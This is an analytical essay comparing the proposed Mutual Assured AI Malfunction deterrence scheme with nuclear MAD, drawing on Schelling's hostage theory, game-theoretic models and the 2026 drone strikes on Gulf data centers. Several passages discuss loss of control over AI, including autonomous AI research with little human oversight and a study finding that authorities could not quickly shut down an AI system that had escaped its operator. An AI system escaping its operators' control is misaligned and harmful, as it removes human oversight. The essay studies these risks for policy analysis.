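# Mutual vulnerability in AI deterrence and in nuclear deterrence

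## Threats against cities and threats against AI projects

Deterrence means discouraging the other side from acting by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. The best-known case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's society even after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a counterpart for artificial intelligence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's leading AI projects. Sabotage here means any attack, covert or open, by cyberattack or physical force, that aims to disable such a project.

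AI deterrence is the general term for a state discouraging a rival from a bid for dominant AI by threatening to disable the project that would build it. MAIM is named after MAD, but under MAIM states threaten a research program and the buildings that house it, whereas under MAD they threatened whole cities. Much of nuclear theory assumes that cities are the targets.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

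Deterrence by punishment is the threat to inflict harm in response to an act, whether or not the act succeeds. For example, a state might threaten to bomb an invader's capital even if it could not hold its own border. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, as when a state mines and garrisons its beaches so heavily that an invader expects a landing to fail.

Strategists also sort threats by target. Countervalue attacks, such as a missile strike on the factories of Leningrad, aim at what a society values, chiefly its people and cities. Counterforce attacks, such as a strike on a Soviet bomber base, aim at the enemy's means of attack, to reduce the harm it can do. The same missile could often be used for either kind of attack.

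A first strike is an attack that tries to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them, for instance a surprise salvo against every silo and bomber base. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive, for instance a submarine launching its missiles after the silos at home are destroyed. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave in San Francisco as US secretary of defense, McNamara (1967) pointed out that "first-strike capability" is ambiguous. It could mean just the ability to shoot first, which any nuclear power has. He adopted the usual sense, in which a state has the capability only if it can eliminate the victim's power to retaliate.

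A little algebra gives the effect of a secure second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, works out the nuclear case for comparison. Let V be what the attacker gains from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the victim, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the attacker's own outlay. Attacking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must exceed

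V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. An attacker with a 90% chance of disarming the victim needs a prize worth about 12 to justify attacking. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth 910, and the required prize grows without limit as π falls toward zero. Deterrence in this model therefore requires both terrible damage and weapons likely to survive an attack and inflict that damage. MAD came to depend on both. Retaliation would hit cities that neither side could defend, and each side kept its weapons where the other could not reach them.

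### Exposed cities, protected weapons

American officials first looked for ways to protect cities. Early in the 1960s, McNamara favored a "no cities" approach, in which the United States would strike Soviet forces, spare the population and hope for the same restraint in return. He also considered protecting Americans directly, with fallout shelters, interceptors and attacks on Soviet bombers and missiles before they left the ground. The Pentagon called all of this damage limitation. But at a White House briefing in September 1963, General Leon Johnson told the president that the United States could not avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, whatever it did, according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University (2018).

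McNamara set out the alternative in a December 1964 Department of Defense memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. The first objective was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies even after a well-planned surprise attack. Damage limitation came second, and he judged that the United States could not buy much of it. If the United States tried to guarantee the survival of more than about 80 percent of its people, the Soviets could defeat the attempt by building more missiles, at a substantially lower additional cost than the American one.

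The same reasoning decided the argument over missile defense. By 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy a system called Nike-X, including local defenses for 25 cities. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised against using it to shield cities from a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union needed an assured-destruction force for essentially the same reasons as the United States, and would enlarge its arsenal to restore one. Both countries would spend a great deal, and Americans would be no safer. He was more open to a light defense against China's few missiles or an accidental launch, and to one that would help 200 to 300 American land-based missiles survive a Soviet attack. Defending weapons could therefore be stabilizing in a way that defending people was not. In 1972 the two governments wrote much of this into the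 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, later reduced to one.

Protecting the weapons was expensive. Another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for the fiscal years 1968 to 1972, compares the Minuteman II missile, in fixed silos, with the submarine-launched Polaris. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. Polaris was cheaper, however, counting only payload that would be ready to fire and would survive a heavy Soviet attack. By that measure, a thousand pounds cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris, whose figure was the same with or without an attack. By the time of the San Francisco speech, the United States had 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, and most of the submarines were hidden at sea at any given time.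 It also had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara saw the Soviets making a similar effort to protect their weapons. He took their new missiles in hardened, scattered silos as a sign that they feared an American first strike, and he wanted US planning to allow for that fear.

In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough. He suggested 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people by his estimate, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industrial capacity. Officials settled on a lower standard. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the US government's published diplomatic record, gives it as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The note cites a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon office that did the calculations.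 They described the standard as a judgment by the secretary of defense that the president and Congress accepted.

That office had estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 percent, and beyond that, further spending would add much less damage. The threshold seems to have been based at least as much on these diminishing returns as on any knowledge of what would frighten the Soviet leadership. In his 1967 speech, McNamara gave another version of the threshold, saying that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry. His analysts had estimated that just 100 warheads would destroy more than half of industry, so he was probably quoting the official threshold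 rather than a forecast.

### What the war plans aimed at

The Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, but it was a poor guide to where they were aimed. The actual plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan. According to a June 1964 Joint Staff review of the plan's guidance, obtained by the National Security Archive, planners sorted targets into three tasks and combined these into five options. The tasks were Alpha for nuclear forces, Bravo for other military targets and Charlie for cities and industry.

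| Option | Occasion | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| I | Preemptive | Nuclear forces |
| II | Preemptive | Nuclear forces and other military targets |
| III | Retaliatory | Nuclear forces |
| IV | Retaliatory | Nuclear forces and other military targets |
| V | Retaliatory | Military targets, cities and industry |

Only one option in five included cities as such. Planners assigned weapons to enemy nuclear forces first, and the guidance set a goal of a 95 percent expectancy of severe damage against the most important of these, compared with 90 percent for other targets. They matched weapons to targets in line with the Polaris calculations. They assigned fast-reacting Minuteman missiles to bomber bases and missile sites, where minutes mattered, and submarines, which could wait, to cities.

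The military options were still large. By 1969 even the smallest, a preemptive strike on nuclear forces, involved about 1,750 nuclear weapons. A 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths from a combined attack on military and urban targets at 70 million, and the Defense Department estimated 55 million for an attack on military targets alone with weapons bursting at ground level. So MAD describes the destruction each side could inflict on the other and knew it could not prevent in return, rather than a plan to bomb only cities. A comparison with AI deterrence is therefore mistaken if it treats the nuclear side as purely countervalue.

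### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals have reason to fear a state that builds it, whether or not that state keeps control of it. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that keeps control could undermine its rivals' security, while one that loses control could undermine everyone's.

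In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, for example, would not reassure Russia. They also discuss the fear of losing control of AI, which centers on what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. Even the allies of a state that tried this would have reason for alarm.

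The proposal works only if such a recursion would produce a lead large enough to justify sabotage and would take long enough for a rival to carry it out. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. They answered that it would take months to years according to most projections.

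If MAIM's proponents are right about the fear, states will attack threatening AI projects whether or not anybody adopts MAIM as a policy. Much of the proposal is therefore meant to bring order to behavior they expect anyway. Its main instrument is an escalation ladder, a graded series of measures that each side understands in advance. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state must know what its rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. This is followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, and then by physical attacks on the data centers. The top step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state climbs as far as it must to stop the project, and the early steps also serve as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the most severe responses for especially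 dangerous work, above all an intelligence recursion. They hope this would push developers toward safer methods.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM would add to MAD, with nuclear arsenals remaining in place. MAIM is also partly a way to preserve nuclear deterrence, because a state whose superintelligence could defeat its rivals' missiles would no longer be subject to MAD. They also draw on nuclear practice in proposing that data centers be built far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill many people, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for leaving data centers unprotected.

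### How far the authors stand by the parallel

The original abstract describes MAIM as "resembling" MAD, the newsletter said that the dynamic mirrors it, and readers took the comparison seriously. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, treats MAIM as a modern analogue of MAD. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, classifies it as an adaptation of MAD based on the mutual vulnerability of AI infrastructure. Critics then examined the conditions that made MAD work and found that MAIM lacked several of them.

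In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja played down the parallel with MAD, calling it "pedagogical" and arguing that the case for MAIM rests on features peculiar to AI. In their view, MAIM relies on preemption rather than on retaliation, as MAD does. A state sabotages a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, and need not wait for an attack. They also set MAIM the more modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify, whereas MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades.

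This is less of a retreat than it may look, because the same abstract that compares MAIM to MAD also contains the phrase "preventive sabotage". In Cold War usage, a preemptive strike responded to intelligence of an imminent attack, while a preventive war began before any attack was imminent. Eisenhower ruled out preventive war against the Soviet Union, but preemptive options remained in American war plans. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project looks more like prevention in this sense. Hendrycks and Khoja can call it preemption only because they count the project itself as the imminent threat.

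MAIM's proponents cite the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program as an example. It fits the preemptive part of MAIM well but the mutual part badly, since Iran had no comparable ability to threaten the American arsenal. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* judged that US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce Tehran into negotiating the program away, had not so far succeeded. Some writers would drop the nuclear comparison altogether. Gibbons (2026), for example, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

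The comparison with nuclear deterrence is worth keeping because AI deterrence is least understood where the two differ. One open question is whether a threat to data centers is purely counterforce or also reaches things a society values for their own sake. Another is whether a threat to wreck machines escapes the objections that philosophers have long made to threatening millions of civilians. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no credible second strike in a race whose winner dominates everyone else, and if that is right, it is unclear what a state loses by sabotaging first. McNamara assumed that both superpowers could and would keep a force able to survive attack, but nothing guarantees that two AI rivals will be equally easy to sabotage or equally able to recover.

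## What a hostage is, and whether an AI project can be one

The economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear balance as an exchange of hostages, but most of his examples are much older than nuclear weapons. In one, taken from Herodotus, Athenian exiles and Spartans besiege the tyrant Hippias on the Acropolis. He has plenty of food and drink and will probably outlast them. Then the besiegers happen to catch the defenders' children as their parents try to get them out of the country. To get the children back, the defenders agree to leave Attica within five days.

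### Hostages in Schelling's work

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An army that uses brute force takes, holds or disables something regardless of what its enemy wants. The power to hurt works only if the enemy chooses to give way to avoid pain. Schelling thought hostages were the purest case of this power. For example, the besiegers of the Acropolis could not take what they wanted, so they took something else and traded it.

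Such a trade works only if the owner of the hostage expects the harm and understands what would bring it on. The owner must also believe that complying will prevent it, since a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Complying must also be less bad for the owner than the harm. Finally, the two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed, because a holder who only wanted the owner to suffer would have nothing to bargain about.

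The holder needs to know what the owner values, which is often hard to find out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a king who sends his daughter to live at an enemy's court as a pledge. The enemy may worry that the king dislikes her. Schelling also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He thought this would remove any chance of the United States starting a nuclear war, but he was less sure that the Russians would be convinced.

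Long-range weapons made it unnecessary to move the hostages. A country that leaves its people undefended has in effect handed them over, even though they are still at home. A stable "balance of terror", by which Schelling meant one where both sides had a secure second strike, was therefore equivalent to exchanging every conceivable hostage.

Hostages are useful only while they are alive. In a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied this to McNamara's "no cities" approach, in which a country attacks enemy weapons so that the enemy cannot use them and spares enemy cities to keep something to bargain with. Schelling insisted that these were separate ideas and each needed its own justification. He found the second idea in a speech by Archidamus, a king of Sparta, who advised treating the enemy's farmland as a hostage that was worth more the better its owners looked after it.

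In all these cases, the hostage is also separate from the act that the holder wants to prevent. The children on the Acropolis were separate from the tyranny, just as Leningrad is separate from a missile attack on Chicago. Harming a hostage therefore does not by itself stop that act. Schelling made this point about the American threat to destroy Soviet society, since a hundred million deaths would not stop a Soviet attack that had already happened.

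### An AI project as a hostage

A hostage is something a state values that its rival can harm but spares as long as the state complies. It must also be separate from the forbidden act. An AI project easily meets part of this description. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. Most laboratories also have weak security. Assuming for now that sabotage would do lasting damage, MAIM's advice against hardening data centers closely follows Schelling's logic, because a state that leaves its project exposed has given its rival a kind of pledge.

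States also value their AI projects, but largely for what the projects might produce. If a government decides not to build superintelligence, it loses most of that value, although it keeps the chips and buildings and can use them for other work. By contrast, deciding not to launch a nuclear attack leaves its cities worth as much as before.

For the same reason, it is unclear what the rival would be sparing. If the rival demands an end to the project, a state that complies has nothing left for the rival to spare. If the rival demands only that the state avoid an intelligence recursion, the state can keep its data centers and ordinary research. Those could serve as hostages, but only if the rival threatened to destroy them along with the recursion.

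The largest difference is that the project is itself the forbidden act, so the saboteur gets what it wanted by wrecking it, much as an army does when it destroys a bridge that an invader needs. This is deterrence by denial. Schelling makes a similar distinction about prisons. A jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of committing crimes succeeds when few have to go there. Likewise, a state that sabotages ten dangerous projects may be very good at denial, but it has deterred none of the people who started them.

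A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to burn cities after a war has started, because sabotage is useful in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody finds out who did it. Anonymous sabotage can work as denial because a developer who expects a training run to fail has a reason not to pay for it. Anonymity would not work for a hostage-taker, who needs the owner to know who is holding the hostage and what would free it.

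The accompanying promise to spare the rival's program if it complies is harder to believe. A holder who kills a hostage loses bargaining power, and so has a reason to keep the hostage safe. A state competing in AI may gain from damaging its rival's program whether or not the rival has complied. This is close to the situation Schelling warned about, in which the two sides' interests are so opposed that they just go ahead and frustrate each other.

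Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and would add better intelligence and stronger defenses. His proposal would remove the threat of attack that MAIM relies on. But MAIM also needs a similar commitment, because a state will not give up a project if its rival might sabotage its other AI work anyway.

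### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

If sabotage is only denial, a state might decide it has little to lose by trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this objection soon after MAIM appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND. A state that obeys the threat gives up its AI program, and one that defies it may have its program wrecked. In their view these losses are essentially the same, so even a threat the state fully believes may not deter it. David Abecassis similarly argued that a determined rival would not lose enough from an attack on its project to be stopped.

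Schelling requires that complying with a threat be less bad for the threatened party than the threatened harm, and a threat against only an AI project may well fail this requirement. A Soviet leader who was deterred from attacking the United States kept Moscow, but a leader who is deterred from building superintelligence gives up the threatened project anyway, and gains only what it would have cost and the avoidance of a confrontation.

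The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. Its analysis *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the threatened harm must outweigh what the other side could gain. Here the possible gain is world dominance, and the possible loss is domination by someone else or destruction by a rival's runaway AI. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, and doubts that delay would deter a state that sees the stakes this way. A strong enough threat would probably have to include broader punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI.

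MIRI has a second reason to consider threatening something other than the AI project. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. But a state needs to see inside its rival's program to know when to carry out the threat, so it would need the inspections before it could use the threat to get them. Threatening something else would avoid this problem. MIRI is unenthusiastic about this option because it considers punishment more likely than denial to lead to uncontrolled escalation. It would prefer to act much earlier, by monitoring and restricting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. This would also be a form of denial, but one more likely to succeed.

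MAIM already includes some punishment, since the top step of its escalation ladder includes threats to targets unrelated to AI. States making those threats would be taking hostages in the ordinary sense. Schelling's example is Mexico City, which the United States captured in 1847 and traded for the territory it wanted. A government that could not reach its rival's data centers might threaten the rival's ports or power stations and offer to spare them if the project stopped. If MIRI is right that denial is too weak, MAIM would deter mainly through these threats, which are also the part of it that most resembles older forms of coercion.

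Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent a state from racing. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats could still push it toward safer methods, and early sabotage would still serve as a warning. If the state ignored the warning and refused to negotiate, its intentions would be much clearer. They doubt that any state would continue no matter what once it expected such a response.

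Their reply is persuasive about delay, but it partly changes the standard of success, since slowing a project and learning about its owner's intentions are valuable even if the owner is not deterred. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also counts delay as success. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. Given that expectation, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25 percent. The last estimate depends mostly on fear of war, a harm well beyond the loss of the project.

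### A racing state's calculation

A simple model shows how much deterrence depends on punishment. Suppose a state is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Let V be what it gains if it succeeds, C the cost of trying, and F the loss it expects if its rival gets there first. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and R the extra punishment the state expects for trying.

A state that stays out expects to lose F. A state that races pays C and R. It then has a chance of 1 − q of gaining V, and a chance of q of failing and losing F, just as if it had stayed out. Racing is the better choice when

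(1 − q)V − qF − C − R > −F,

which simplifies to

(1 − q)(V + F) > C + R.

Success is worth V + F because the winner also avoids being beaten. To deter the state, q must exceed 1 − (C + R)/(V + F). The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | V | F | C | R | Deterred if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial only, no fear of the rival | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
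| Denial only, with fear of the rival | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| The same, after costly hardening | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Denial with punishment | 100 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Denial only, with smaller stakes | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |

With denial alone, sabotage has to be very reliable. A state that values the prize at ten times the cost will race even if it expects to fail 89 percent of the time, and fear of the rival makes it slightly more willing. This is the RAND objection in numbers. If the state also expects a punishment as large as the prize, sabotage that works just over a quarter of the time is enough to deter it. Without sabotage, the punishment would have to exceed 140. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues for a similar threat, a public agreement to punish cheats by more than they have gained.

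The model also supports some of what Hendrycks and Khoja say. If a state must triple its spending to protect the project, the required reliability of sabotage falls from 0.93 to 0.80, although the protection will presumably make sabotage less reliable too. A threat that is too weak to stop a state racing can still affect how it races. With F at 50, no punishment and an 80 percent chance of sabotage, a recursion leaves the state 20 better off than staying out. The state should therefore prefer a slower method that also costs 10 and that rivals would leave alone if its results are worth more than 30, a fifth of what a successful recursion would be worth.

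Some of the disagreement about MAIM is about V and F. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China could stay competitive by stealing American models, and that a country behind in AI could still protect its nuclear forces. If either argument is right, the stakes are smaller, as in the last row of the table. A state is then easier to deter, but its rivals also have less reason to attack.

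Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, the example exaggerates the temptation to race. V should at least reflect the chance that a successful project escapes its owner's control, and a state that took this risk seriously might set V close to zero.

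A country can also reduce F on its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever happens in the race. Without punishment, this makes little difference in the model, since cutting F from 50 to zero lowers the required q only from 0.93 to 0.90. But with a punishment of 100, a state whose F is zero would not race even if sabotage never worked.

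Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that punishment falls on winners and losers alike. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack, and presumably it could prevent punishment too. If only failed projects suffer the penalty of 100, sabotage must work more than 56 percent of the time instead of 27 percent.

The second is that the rival behaves the same whether the state complies or not. Suppose instead that the rival would hold back if the state did, but would press ahead after sabotaging the state for cheating. The state then loses nothing by staying out, but still loses 50 if its attempt fails. Even without punishment, the required reliability falls from 0.93 to 0.60. Being sabotaged is now worse for the state than halting, which is the best answer to Rehman and colleagues. Delaney thinks such an exchange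 is plausible, because a China alarmed enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own. It is difficult, however, to prove that the rival has held back.

In the model, the state is also risk-neutral. MIRI notes that a high chance of failure might deter cautious leaders even when racing has the better average outcome. But leaders who are very afraid of losing the race will also see staying out as risky.

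### Harder cases

The discussion so far has treated an AI project as a single thing that a government owns and wants. Real projects differ in how far they have progressed, who depends on them and who controls them.

A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. No hospital or bank stops working if it fails, because nobody is using the model yet. Almost all of the run's value lies in what it might produce, so an attack on it is close to pure denial. The threat of attack also weakens as the run goes on, because the owner ignores money already spent when deciding whether to continue. If only 2 of the 10 units of cost remain, sabotage has to succeed about 99 percent of the time to make stopping worthwhile. A government that wants to deter a training run should therefore make its threat before the run begins. MIRI adds that developers can return to an earlier saved version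 after an attack, so even successful sabotage may only delay them.

A model that the economy already depends on is much more like a city. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Such a model is a hostage because even a country with no plans for superintelligence would suffer if a rival disabled it, and because the owner can comply with the rival's demands without losing the model. The owner would end the dangerous research and keep the service running.

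The same data center may run an AI service and train its successor. Schelling recognized that some acts both disable an enemy and hurt it, and sabotaging such a data center would do both. The added harm would make the threat more frightening, but it would also make the sabotage look like an attack on the whole society. Delaney expects that a victim might see more hostility in it than the attacker intended.

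A project would make a poor hostage if its own government wanted to stop it. For example, a private company might be racing toward superintelligence against the government's wishes. The government would still object to foreign sabotage on its territory, and might retaliate for that reason, but it would hardly regret losing the project.

Even a government that wanted to comply with a rival's clear and believable threat might be unable to do so quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough. If the company refused to cooperate, officials would probably have to go through the courts. Backup generators have also kept data centers running in two recent cases after they lost their connection to the grid.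 Stopping a company whose system was still under control could be even harder, because the emergency would be less obvious.

The threat might work better on the company than on the government. Schelling observed that German bombs could frighten individual Londoners in 1940 without coercing Churchill, who saw the disruption mainly as a loss of efficiency. Similarly, a government might see a wrecked data center as a setback or even a relief, while the company's investors see it as a ruinous loss. The investors could stop funding the project, whatever their government wanted.

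## Whether AI deterrence is aimed only at military capability

Because sabotage works mainly by denial, it seems natural to call MAIM a counterforce posture. Under MAIM, a state would wreck an AI project before its owner could turn the results into weapons, just as a nuclear counterforce strike destroys missiles before their owner can launch them. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea in roughly these terms, arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defense.

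MAIM also seems to spare people. Its main targets are computers and the equipment around them. Its supporters want developers to build data centers in rural areas so that, in AI Frontiers' summary, a rival could attack them without civilian casualties.

If this is right, AI deterrence keeps the threat to an enemy's weapons but drops the one to its cities. For that to hold, an AI project would have to be the same kind of target as a missile. A rival would also have to be able to disable the project without disabling much else, and would have to leave other targets alone if its sabotage failed.

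### Missiles, factories and enrichment plants

In *Two Myths about Counterforce*, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton (2023) cites a US Department of Defense handbook's list of typical counterforce targets: delivery systems for nuclear weapons, command centers, and storage sites for weapons of mass destruction. He points out that many people wrongly take "counterforce" to mean that the United States aims only at such targets. Everything on the list already exists and could soon play a part in an attack. An AI project is at an earlier stage, and its closest nuclear equivalents are missile factories and uranium enrichment plants.

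American planners have classified industry that supports a military in several ways. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) grouped the Soviet aircraft industry with air bases and atomic stockpiles, as targets for the first attack. It left the rest of the Soviet bloc's war-making potential for a second attack. Later plans kept industry separate. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the US Congress's audit office, lists nuclear forces, other military forces, leadership and war-supporting industry as separate categories in the nuclear war plan. Acton reports that the 2009 plan, the most recent to be even partly public, distinguished "WMD infrastructure" from "war supporting infrastructure". An enrichment plant making bomb material would presumably count as WMD infrastructure, and a tank factory as war supporting infrastructure.

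In 1995, US doctrine defined countervalue targeting to include industries that help an enemy wage war, so even an arms factory would be a countervalue target. In Nukestrat's *Doctrine for Joint Nuclear Operations*, Hans Kristensen describes how the term disappeared from a 2005 draft after US Strategic Command decided that countervalue targeting violated international law. The command proposed calling it "critical infrastructure targeting" instead, but the other commands refused. Kristensen says that planning against such targets continued anyway, so changing the terminology doesn't necessarily change the targets.

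The distinction between attacking forces and attacking industry matters because it affects how many people nearby die. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which the Office of Technology Assessment prepared for Congress in 1979, gives government estimates for Soviet attacks on the United States that did not target people as such, assuming Americans did not evacuate. An attack on nuclear forces alone would kill up to 11 percent of the population. Adding other military targets would raise the toll to between 14 and 27 percent, and adding economic targets as well would raise it to between 35 and 77 percent.

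An AI project is more like an enrichment plant than a missile silo. In a nuclear program like Iran's, which MAIM's proponents cite as a parallel, the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the attacker is acting on a forecast of what the owner will do. Strategists usually call this counterproliferation, an effort to stop a state from acquiring weapons. Like counterforce, it aims to reduce the harm an enemy can do, but the attacker has much less evidence of how the target will be used. A missile in a silo is plainly a weapon, and uranium enriched to 90 percent has few uses besides bombs, but a half-trained AI model might later be used to design weapons or mostly to write business software.

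The law of armed conflict treats future use in a similar way. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, a building can be a military objective because of how armed forces use it now or plan to use it. But its contribution to military action must be real and discernible, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A data center doesn't qualify just because it once trained a model that the military now uses. A training run meant for military use could meet this test, but an attack would be much harder to justify if the run's owner only might find a military use for the result later.

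### What else runs in a data center

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A third AWS data center, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). AWS divides each cloud region into zones so that the others can keep running if one fails. The attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

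*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. None of these services was involved in building superintelligence, but they failed because they shared buildings and power with whatever Iran meant to hit. Just Security found that the UAE data centers were still not working normally on March 11.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the site's role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Plenty of evidence shows that armed forces use commercial clouds. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that AWS hosts the US military's Maven Smart System and that Ukraine runs its Delta battle management system on a public cloud. The Pentagon also has a $9 billion cloud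 contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Kahn cites reports that American forces attacking Iran relied on Claude, an Anthropic model hosted on AWS, to assess intelligence, pick out targets and simulate battles.

It is less clear whether the damaged buildings did any military work. Just Security found no public information that they did, and thought the most sensitive American work was unlikely to be there, since US rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on US bases. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the buildings did military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of clients or say where each client's work runs, and they can move the work between sites. A state trying to sabotage an AI project would have the same problem. It might know which company was training a dangerous model without knowing which buildings the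 company was using, or who else was using them.

Just Security notes that data centers can train and update AI models as well as run them. Much of the same hardware can do both, so an operator can train a new model on chips that served customers the week before. There is no indication that a frontier training run was under way at the sites attacked in the Gulf, so those attacks are not evidence about an attack on one. They do show how much else can fail when a military attack hits a shared site.

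How much an attack disables depends partly on the method. An intruder who corrupts the files of one training run may leave every other customer of the data center unaffected. Just Security suggests that a cyber operation might disable particular servers, or cut off military users, without wrecking the building. Physical attacks are less selective. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, says that destroying some of a data center's chillers can take it fully offline. That would stop a training run without a direct hit on the servers, but it would also stop everything else running there.

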